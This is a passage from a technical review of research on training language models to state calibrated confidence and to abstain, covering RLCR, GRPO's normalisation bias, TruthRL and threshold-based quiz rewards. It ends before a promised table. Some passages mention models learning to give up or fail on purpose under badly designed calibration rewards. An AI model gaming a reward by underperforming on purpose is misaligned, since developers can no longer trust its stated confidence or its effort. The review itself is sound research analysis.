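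Other researchers have found little or no loss of accuracy on the same test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 52.9% after correctness-only training, 59.5% after RLCR and 57.9% after DCPO. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.9% with correctness-only training and 47.3% with RLCR for a different 7-billion-parameter model. Wang, Zuo and colleagues did find a trade-off when they varied the weight of the Brier term, since no weight consistently improved both accuracy and calibration.

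Scoring the answer and the stated confidence separately doesn't make a model try lower confidence levels. On MinervaMath, Wang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 29% for DCPO and 23% for RLCR. Adding their warm-up reduced DCPO's error to 9%.

### How GRPO can distort confidence

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can itself make confidence less accurate. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies models that predict the probability of an uncertain event, such as the result of an experiment. All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome.

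Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains one prediction of 0.7 and one of 0.9. The table uses the Brier score as the reward.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward at 0.7 | Reward at 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.32 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.8 |

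The accurate prediction of 0.7 gets a higher average reward than 0.9, because 0.9 is penalized heavily in the less common cases where it turns out wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gains from predicting 0.9 count as much as the large losses. The gains are more frequent, so training moves the model towards 0.9.

Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO on 20 categories of invented questions, each with its own hidden probability. Training pushed predictions to 0.99, the highest available value, in categories with a probability above 0.5, and to 0.01, the lowest, in those below. Calibration error was 0.24, but fell to 0.002 when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. In that test, the error was 0.29 with the division and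 0.04 without it.

The bias pushes stated confidence towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. It would make confidence too low on tasks a model usually fails, so it can't explain why models remain overconfident on hard tasks. It could explain why they remain overconfident on tasks they usually solve.

The bias may also be smaller under RLCR, where each attempt has its own answer and outcome. In a large group with a mixture of right and wrong answers, chance has little effect on the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec trained their models with log-likelihood, a form of log loss, and studied the Brier score only by calculation. Still, it is easy to leave out the division by the standard deviation, and Finlay and colleagues did so for every method they compared.

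### An agent that learns which tasks it will fail

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can work on tasks the model mostly fails. The agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, does household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld and succeeds about 20% of the time. At each step it writes an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. It makes six attempts at each training task, and the reward compares every stated confidence with that attempt's outcome.

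Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. Each was based on the Brier score, with an added term to keep confidence from bunching together or settling at 0 or 1. The table gives the results on 128 new tasks, with the range across the four versions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Calibration error, first three steps | 0.28 | 0.05–0.13 |
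| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

A version that rewarded the agent only for writing its confidence in the right format left calibration error at 0.43, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

The fall in calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 overstates the agents' improvement. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belong to a successful attempt. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were hardly better, at 0.044 to 0.054. Hathidara says that much of the drop in calibration error comes from learning this base rate.

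The first three steps of each attempt are a fairer test, because long failures don't dominate them and about 20% belong to successful attempts. Always stating 20% confidence on these steps would give a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents did slightly better, scoring 0.137 to 0.157, so they had learned a little more than the average success rate. Two of the four were underconfident, stating about 10% confidence, which was about half their real chance of success.

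The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. Before training, when it always chose its most likely output, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of each of 64 tasks. After training, its confidence at the first step separated tasks it would solve from tasks it would fail, before it had seen the result of any action. Of the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, 56–66% came from successful attempts, up from 49%.

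The agent did not clearly improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it. The comparison is weak, though, because few tasks had both successes and failures. The estimated changes are based on 7 to 13 tasks, and their margins of error are so wide that they don't rule out a moderate gain or loss.

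The reward helps explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, the calibration reward favours lower confidence at every step, including the first, just as it does when all four answers to a question are wrong. The agent can then learn to recognize that kind of task from its description. To learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones, it needs groups that contain both, and some sign in the early steps of how an attempt will end.

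In this study, high starting confidence didn't prevent learning. With one version of the reward, average confidence during training fell gradually from 0.71 to 0.15 over 120 rounds. Hathidara kept the groups in which every attempt failed and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Either choice may have helped, but the study didn't test them separately.

An experiment on recorded attempts at an online shopping task somewhat supports leaving out the division. As in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, every response in a group was scored against the same outcome. GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and omits the division, reached 0.80 and 0.88. These runs rewarded ranking successes above failures, so Bereket and Leskovec's calculation doesn't directly apply.

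The ALFWorld results come from a small model, with one training run for each version of the reward. In a check with a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could be chance. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent got better at predicting early on which attempts at the same task would succeed. But its AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the agent rewarded only for format.

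Hathidara selected 45 training tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the agent never trained on tasks known to be entirely beyond it.

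## Tasks harder than or unlike the training tasks

RLCR makes models less overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, often by a lot. But much of the change comes from the models stating middling confidence on almost everything, which makes their stated confidence more accurate on hard tasks and less accurate on easy ones.

### RLCR one dataset at a time

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR reduced the average calibration error on six unfamiliar datasets from 0.46 to 0.21. That average doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the results include both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar mix within single benchmarks.

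The table lists the six datasets from hardest to easiest for the model trained on HotpotQA. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 contains competition problems. The last column gives the Brier score the model would get if it stated its overall accuracy on that dataset as its confidence in every answer.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE: correctness only | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: RLCR | Brier score: RLCR | Brier score: constant confidence |
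|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error on the four hardest datasets, made no difference on GSM8K and more than tripled the error on CommonsenseQA. The model trained with RLCR was worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on the two hardest datasets. On GPQA, its AUROC was within the margin of error of 0.50, so it may have done no better than chance.

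If the model always stated 12% confidence on SimpleQA, which is its accuracy there, its Brier score would be 0.11, less than half of RLCR's 0.24. RLCR clearly beat this constant-confidence strategy only on TriviaQA. No model could use the strategy in practice, because it would have to know its accuracy on each dataset in advance. But on SimpleQA, GPQA, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, the model lost more from miscalibrated confidence than it gained from ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

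RLCR does better than stating the same confidence for every question in all six datasets. The best single value would be the model's average accuracy across them, 56%, which would give an average Brier score of 0.25. RLCR's average is 0.21, so its confidence carries some useful information about unfamiliar questions.

Transfer from mathematics to obscure facts was worse. Damani and colleagues trained another model on 15,000 problems from BigMath and tested it on SimpleQA. The model answered 12.0% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.52. Its Brier score was 0.43, about four times what it would have scored by always stating 12% confidence.

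A supervised warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty reduced the error on SimpleQA to 0.40 and raised AUROC to 0.60. But the model's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, but AUROC across those datasets fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the apparent improvement in self-assessment may therefore have come from mistakes that were easy to notice.

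### How confident the model was on average

Damani and colleagues don't report average confidence for each dataset, but it can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because ECE counts errors in both directions. The HotpotQA-trained model's average confidence is therefore at most 46% on SimpleQA (accuracy of 12 plus ECE of 34) and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA (91 minus 30).

There are limits in the other direction too. A model can be underconfident only about answers that are right, and only 12% of answers on SimpleQA were. Underconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.12 of the 0.34 error, which leaves at least 0.22 for overconfidence. Average confidence was therefore at least 10 percentage points above accuracy, or at least 22%. The same reasoning, applied to the wrong answers on CommonsenseQA, shows that average confidence there was at most 79%.

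| Test set | Accuracy | Lowest possible average confidence | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 61% | 79% |

The model was overconfident on SimpleQA by at least 10 points and underconfident on CommonsenseQA by at least 12. Its average confidence was probably close to 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. An average of 22% on SimpleQA would require zero confidence in every right answer, but the model's AUROC shows that it tended to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

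The bounds also show that the model's average confidence differed by at least 15 points between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, so it distinguished between the two datasets. It could have been responding to something superficial, such as CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice format. TriviaQA is a more informative comparison because, like SimpleQA, it asks short factual questions with no supporting passages. Average confidence on TriviaQA was at least 54%, so the model was at least 8 points less confident about SimpleQA's obscure facts than about ordinary trivia, while its accuracy on the two datasets differed by 49 points.

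The mathematics-trained model's confidence could have been anywhere from 42% to 66% on SimpleQA and from 56% to 76% on CommonsenseQA. These ranges overlap, so the model may have been equally confident on both tests, even though it nearly always answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly and CommonsenseQA questions correctly.

Averages can't show whether the model recognized individual mistakes. On the question about the Jerlov Award, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. Its analysis included a sensible reason for doubt, that the name was not well known in oceanography. But 25% is twice the model's success rate on such questions.

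### A classifier that did well by being pessimistic

In the same study, Damani and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to estimate whether the correctness-only model's answers to HotpotQA questions were right, using the Brier score as its training loss. This classifier looks far better than RLCR on SimpleQA, with a calibration error of 0.06 compared with RLCR's 0.34. Its Brier score was 0.11, but its AUROC was 0.60, the same as RLCR's.

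Its results on GSM8K explain why. The correctness-only model got 80% of those problems right, but the classifier's calibration error was 0.63. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.20 of that, so the classifier must have been underconfident. The figures fit an average confidence of about 17%, close to what it gave on SimpleQA (at most 18%). That level was right for SimpleQA but far too low for GSM8K.

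A simpler classifier, which read the correctness-only model's internal state, had a calibration error of 0.12 on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA its error was 0.81, so it probably gave an average confidence of about 10% to answers that were right 91% of the time. Good calibration on a single hard dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to recognize difficulty. The method also needs to give high confidence on an easy dataset.

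### Harder problems of the same kind

Transfer works better when the new tasks are harder but otherwise resemble the training tasks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They assume that a user sets a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. The reward for each answer is its average score across all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals RLCR's reward.

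The model's tests covered two years of AIME problems, the harder BeyondAIME set and SimpleQA. The table uses a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't depend on bins.

| Test set | Accuracy after training | Calibration error: before | After | AUROC: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
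| BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

As the mathematics got harder, the trained model's calibration error grew from 0.03 to 0.18, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. A developer could largely correct the confidence scores on BeyondAIME with a small set of graded answers. This is the best evidence that a calibration reward can work on tasks harder than the training tasks, though the model still solved two in five of the BeyondAIME problems.

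On SimpleQA, the model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 even though training included no factual questions. A uniform fall in confidence can't raise AUROC. But the model's average confidence was still around 50%, while only 6% of its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.05 it would have got by always stating 6%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. They point out that their small model's calibration error on SimpleQA is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is 0.45. But Gemini answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, so it would have had an error of 0.46 if it had stated 100% confidence every time. The small model answered 6% correctly, so its similar error means it stated much lower confidence than Gemini, but it was still badly overconfident.

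They also tested a different source of confidence, the critic, which is a network that predicts the reward during one kind of reinforcement learning. On BeyondAIME, its calibration error of 0.06 was the lowest of any method they tried. On SimpleQA, its error of 0.67 was worse than that of stated confidence, although its AUROC of 0.73 was slightly better. The critic's ranking of answers carried over to factual questions much better than its calibration did.

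### A model that states about 65% on everything

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides a second set of RLCR results, which it uses as a baseline for its own method. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 BigMath problems and tested it on eleven datasets. The table compares the results with what the model would have scored by stating 65% confidence in every answer. StrategyQA questions take several unstated steps to answer, and AMC 2023 problems come from a US school competition.

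| Test set | Accuracy | ECE: RLCR | ECE: always 65% | Brier score: RLCR | Brier score: always 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPQA | 40% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| HotpotQA | 47% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| NQ-Open | 49% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| AMC 2023 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
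| MATH-500 | 57% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BigMath | 66% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| StrategyQA | 68% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The match is close on both measures, across tests where accuracy ranged from 7% to 90%. This is hard to explain unless the model gave most answers a confidence near 65%, about its success rate (66%) on held-out problems of the kind it trained on. If so, its calibration error on TriviaQA was low only because it happened to get 60% of those questions right. AUROC averaged 0.54 over the six non-mathematics datasets, so the small variations in confidence carried little information about which answers were correct.

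Lee and Lee also ran their own version of Wu and colleagues' approach. Most of its accuracy and ECE figures are consistent with an average confidence of about 70%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than roughly chance, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53 on every dataset. This conflicts with the strong results reported by Wu and colleagues, who used a newer model that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well before any calibration training.

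Confidence varied more in the original RLCR models. Damani and colleagues' accuracy and ECE figures imply that their mathematics-trained model's average confidence was at most 54% on GPQA and at least 77% on GSM8K. Both studies used the same base model, but Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question during training and Lee and Lee sampled 8, among other differences. Sampling fewer responses gives less variety in confidence for each question, which may make it harder for a model to learn more than the average. Neither study reports repeated training runs, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

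Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model report a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For a right answer, the reward subtracts a penalty if the two confidences differ. For a wrong answer, it subtracts a penalty that grows with confidence in the reasoning. On the six non-mathematics datasets, average calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, but AUROC was 0.54 for both. On SimpleQA, AUROC fell from 0.52 to 0.45, so wrong answers tended to get slightly more confidence than right ones.

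RL-ARC's lower error seems to come mainly from stating lower confidence. Its figures are consistent with an average confidence of 54–58% on SimpleQA, GPQA, HotpotQA and NQ-Open. On StrategyQA, where the model got 74% right, RL-ARC's error was 0.19, about twice RLCR's. The reward itself slightly encourages understating confidence. With the weights that Lee and Lee use, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 47%.

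The researchers tested whether their gains came from matching confidence to the right answers or only from changing the overall distribution of confidence values. They randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's stated confidence values among its answers. Average calibration error on the non-mathematics datasets was 0.50 for correctness-only training, 0.19 with the shuffled values and 0.16 with the original ones. They rightly conclude that it matters which answer gets which value, but about nine tenths of the improvement over correctness-only training remained after shuffling.

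After RLCR, the confidence of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, did vary between datasets, averaging at least 85% on GSM8K and at most 57% on SimpleQA. But much of the model's ability to separate right from wrong answers predated the training. Over the six non-mathematics datasets, AUROC was 0.65 before RLCR and 0.66 after, while calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.22. On SimpleQA, AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.60 and calibration error from 0.62 to 0.46.

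### Other ways of training confidence

Distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another, can also make a model overconfident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied the case where the teacher is the same model with extra help, such as a worked solution. The teacher is nearly always right and states confidence close to 100%, so the student learns to state the same confidence without that help. To correct this, they replaced the confidence in the training text with the student's own success rate.

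Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use software tools and tested it on chemistry questions. With ordinary distillation, the model got 36.7% right and had a calibration error of 0.60. With the corrected confidence, the calibration error was 0.36. They describe this as a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into reliable confidence.

A simpler possible explanation is that the corrected model carried its typical tool-use confidence over to chemistry almost unchanged. On tool use, it succeeded 70.6% of the time and stated an average confidence of 69.9%. If it got about 37% of the chemistry questions right, as the ordinary distilled model did, then an error of 0.36 corresponds to an average confidence of about 73%. After the researchers trained it on chemistry too, the error fell to 0.13.

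*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) argues that transfer depends on the type of task, and distinguishes reasoning tasks from retrieval tasks, which involve finding or copying information. Training confidence on one task often improved calibration on others of the same type, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on tasks of the other type. Asking for two separate confidences, one in the reasoning and one in having found the right evidence, restored the transfer with supervised training alone.

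RLCR's results only partly fit this explanation. The weak transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA is consistent with it, but the model trained on HotpotQA also did well on mathematics. Its AUROC on MATH-500 rose from 0.59 before training to 0.72, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 47% to 45%. HotpotQA requires a model both to find passages and to reason across them, so training on it may train both kinds of confidence.

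### A skill or a habit?

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR carries over to other tasks. The model writes out its doubts before giving a confidence score, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves during training, and it uses the same internal representations to solve problems and to judge its solutions. Their other experiments give some evidence on each.

Writing out doubts helps RLCR's calibration on the six unfamiliar datasets but, as on HotpotQA, it isn't the main cause of the improvement. Removing the written analysis raised average calibration error only from 0.21 to 0.26.

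The evidence for shared representations and continual adjustment comes from AUROC. A separate classifier trained on HotpotQA with log loss nearly matched RLCR on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69. On the unfamiliar datasets, the classifier dropped to 0.58, while RLCR stayed at 0.68. Adding calibration training to a model that had already finished learning to answer gave 0.57 on those datasets. But the calibration errors of these two alternatives, 0.24 and 0.25, were not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. A method can therefore achieve much of the reduction in calibration error with little ability to recognize mistakes on new tasks. RLCR also improved that ability, at least in the original experiments.

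The main alternative explanation is that confidence drifts toward the model's success rate in training, because reporting that rate earns the most reward on average when the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model may then report the same number on an unfamiliar question if it can't detect that the question is difficult.

If a model's stated confidence drifted toward its average success rate in training, the model would be overconfident on tasks harder than the training tasks and underconfident on easier ones. The RLCR model fit this pattern: it was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. A model that succeeded on half its training tasks would state about 50% confidence even on tasks it can't do at all, where a warning matters most. Developers often choose training problems that the model sometimes solves, which keeps the average well above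 zero.

Drift alone wouldn't produce an AUROC above 0.7 on four of RLCR's six unfamiliar datasets, the rise from 0.56 to 0.70 that Wu and colleagues found on SimpleQA, or lower confidence on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. These results fit better if confidence starts from the training average and moves up or down with whatever evidence the model can use. Confidence moved further from that average in the stronger models and the original RLCR runs than in Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5 model. On the hardest factual questions, though, all the models' confidence stayed much closer to the middle of the scale than to their actual accuracy.

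### Telling the two apart

The most direct test would change only the success rate in training. HotpotQA-Modified makes this easy, because a developer could remove the needed passages from a tenth of the questions in one training set and from nine tenths in another. If drift is the right explanation, the second model would be less confident than the first on every unfamiliar dataset, including easy ones. The differences would be much smaller if the models had learned to judge difficulty.

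Existing results allow a rough version of this comparison. Damani and colleagues' two RLCR models correctly answered 44% of held-out HotpotQA-Modified questions and 69% of held-out BigMath problems, respectively. Both got 12% right on SimpleQA, where their average confidence was probably close to the upper limits of 46% and 66%. This confidence gap of about 20 points is nearly as large as the gap in training success, as expected from drift. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the possible ranges of average confidence on CommonsenseQA are similar for the two models, and the training sets differ in subject as well as difficulty.

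Researchers could also learn more from shuffling by doing it in two ways. Shuffling confidence among the answers to one dataset removes any information about individual answers but keeps the dataset's average. Shuffling across all the datasets removes both. If the first does little harm and the second does a lot, the model has learned which kinds of task it fails but not which answers are wrong. If neither does much harm, it has learned only a typical level of confidence.

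Another option is to make a task steadily harder until success is practically impossible, as the lifespan study did by narrowing the margin. A model could be asked to guess the last digit of a random number, then the last two, and so on up to eight. The right confidence is known without grading the answers, and it falls from one in ten to one in a hundred million. A model that has learned to judge difficulty would lower its confidence to match, while one that relies on its training average would level off well above zero.

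Damani and colleagues also sampled repeated answers to check whether a model's stated confidence levels contradicted each other. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. A model that gives four different names and states 45% for each has a total of 180%. After RLCR training, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 100%, though by much less than after correctness-only training.

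## Using confidence to decide when not to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the model's confidence is informative, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage.

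A threshold filters out no answers if the model never states confidence below it. The correctness-only model in the SimpleQA test always stated at least 85% confidence, so a user who set the threshold at 80% would have received all its wrong answers. Calibration training lowers stated confidence, and the user gains more if it falls further for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Declining a question or a whole kind of question

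Suppose two models each answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, getting 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. One model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the other states one confidence level for all the easy questions and another for all the hard ones.

| | Sorting model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 80% on all 100 (80 right) |
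| Hard questions | 80% on 20 answers (16 right), 5% on the other 80 (4 right) | 20% on all 100 (20 right) |

Both models have a calibration error of zero. Now a user tells them to abstain whenever their confidence is below 50%.

| | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, answering everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Flat model, 50% threshold | 80 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
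| Sorting model, 50% threshold | 92 | 8 | 50% | 8% |

The flat model's risk falls from 50% to 20% because it declines every hard question. This benefit doesn't require the ability to recognize individual mistakes. Among the hard questions, though, the flat model can only choose at random which to answer, so its risk is 80% however many it answers. The sorting model can answer a fifth of the hard questions at a risk of 20%.

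Even the flat model benefits only if its confidence on hard tasks falls below the threshold. A model that states about 65% confidence on everything, as Lee and Lee's RLCR model seemed to, would decline nothing at a 50% threshold and everything at 70%.

The risk-coverage curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. If the sorting model stated 99%, 90%, 70% and 60% in place of its four confidence levels, its curve would be the same, but a 50% threshold would no longer stop any wrong answers. A developer with graded examples could find a better threshold, but a user without them has to rely on the stated confidence, so calibration matters as well as discrimination. Tan and colleagues mention a reward that directly optimizes the area under this curve and point out that it isn't a proper scoring rule.

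### A penalty that sets the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Their alternative is a quiz with an announced threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

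$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A well-calibrated model should therefore answer when its confidence is above $t$ and abstain when it is below. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

Telling a model about the penalty has little effect by itself. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) explicitly allowed frontier models to abstain on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and warned them of severe penalties for mistakes. The models rarely abstained and kept giving wrong answers, even at a penalty of 100, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence. At that penalty, a model that answers everything and gets 95% right would average about −4 points per question, compared with 0 for abstaining.

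OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, argues that models can avoid false statements of this kind by abstaining when uncertain. The GSM8K results suggest that models need training to do this.

### Paying for "I don't know"

The most direct training method is to use the quiz rule as the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. If eight attempts at a question in GRPO training include one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5. Training therefore reinforces the abstentions, and the right answer more strongly. Training discourages abstaining only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

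If all eight attempts are wrong and none abstains, every reward is −1 and the model learns nothing.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering four sets of factual questions without access to documents. The comparison model received −1 for either an abstention or a wrong answer, and it almost entirely stopped abstaining.

| Test set | Right: comparison | Right: TruthRL | Wrong: comparison | Wrong: TruthRL | Declined: TruthRL |
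|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 47.4% | 43.8% | 52.6% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| CRAG | 42.8% | 38.7% | 57.2% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 33.2% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 16.4% | 8.2% | 83.6% | 16.0% | 75.8% |

On average, wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5% and right answers from 36.7% to 31.0%. The model avoided about seven wrong answers for each right answer it gave up, which is a good trade for most purposes.

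The loss of right answers was greatest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. The model gave only half as many right answers there as the comparison model, which answered everything. It was somewhat able to tell which questions it could answer, since 34% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 16% for the comparison model. But under TruthRL's reward, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and the model still answered too often on these questions, the ones it was worst at. It got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, a net score of about −8 points per hundred questions, when declining them all would have scored 0. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, was also worst at these questions and answered them too often, getting 5.3% wrong and 3.6% right.

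Reinforcement learning worked better than training the model on examples of which questions to decline. To make those examples, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the target. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way gave 9.8% right answers and 11.3% wrong ones on average. With TruthRL, the reinforcement learning method, it gave nearly twice as many right answers (18.6%) and a similar share of wrong ones (12.9%).

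Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty while training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Models trained with larger penalties made fewer errors, and a larger share of the answers they did give were right. However, each model has its threshold built in, so a user with a different tolerance for error needs a different model.

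### One threshold or all of them

Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model that would adapt to any threshold. For each mathematics problem they drew $t$ at random, told the model its value, and applied the quiz rule. The model learned to abstain, but the stated threshold had little effect on its behavior. It abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer has no penalty, and its ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as the threshold rose. Wu and colleagues think random thresholds made the reward too noisy to learn from.

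They had more success when the model stated a confidence $c$ and a program applied the threshold afterwards. The reward, as mentioned earlier, is the average score across all thresholds. To keep penalties finite, they first rescale the quiz rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining $2t-1$. Answering then earns $2p-1$ on average, so it still pays exactly when $p > t$. The program answers whenever $t$ is below $c$ and abstains otherwise, so a right answer earns

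$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^c (-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, since $1-(1-c)^2 = 2c-c^2$. RLCR can therefore be understood as training for good decisions at every threshold, while TruthRL trains for a single one. Tan and colleagues proved more generally that any reward meeting the weaker form of their conditions for a safe reward is a weighted average of quiz rules, possibly with a fixed bonus for right answers. A developer who cares mostly about thresholds near 90% could give those more weight without encouraging the model to fail on purpose.

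Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their abstention reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. On HotpotQA, the resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They explain that an abstention reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold.

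The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model trained with the abstention reward. To get confidence scores, Damani and colleagues told this model never to abstain, then tested it on a skill it had not been trained in. The results don't show how well it would have chosen which questions to decline.

They also worry that a model that learns to decline hard questions will stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them. That would be a serious problem on the tasks where a model has most to learn, and it resembles how models give up when calibration rewards are badly designed. They didn't see this in their test, where both models got 62.1% right, but those questions came with all the passages needed to answer them.

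A model's stated confidence can also help choose among several answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence, the RLCR model was more accurate than with an ordinary majority vote.

### What a 50% threshold achieves in practice

Wu and colleagues measured how often a 50% confidence threshold leads to a good decision, meaning the model either answers correctly or declines a question it would have got wrong. The table gives results on BeyondAIME and SimpleQA for their mathematics-trained Qwen3-4B model and two larger models.

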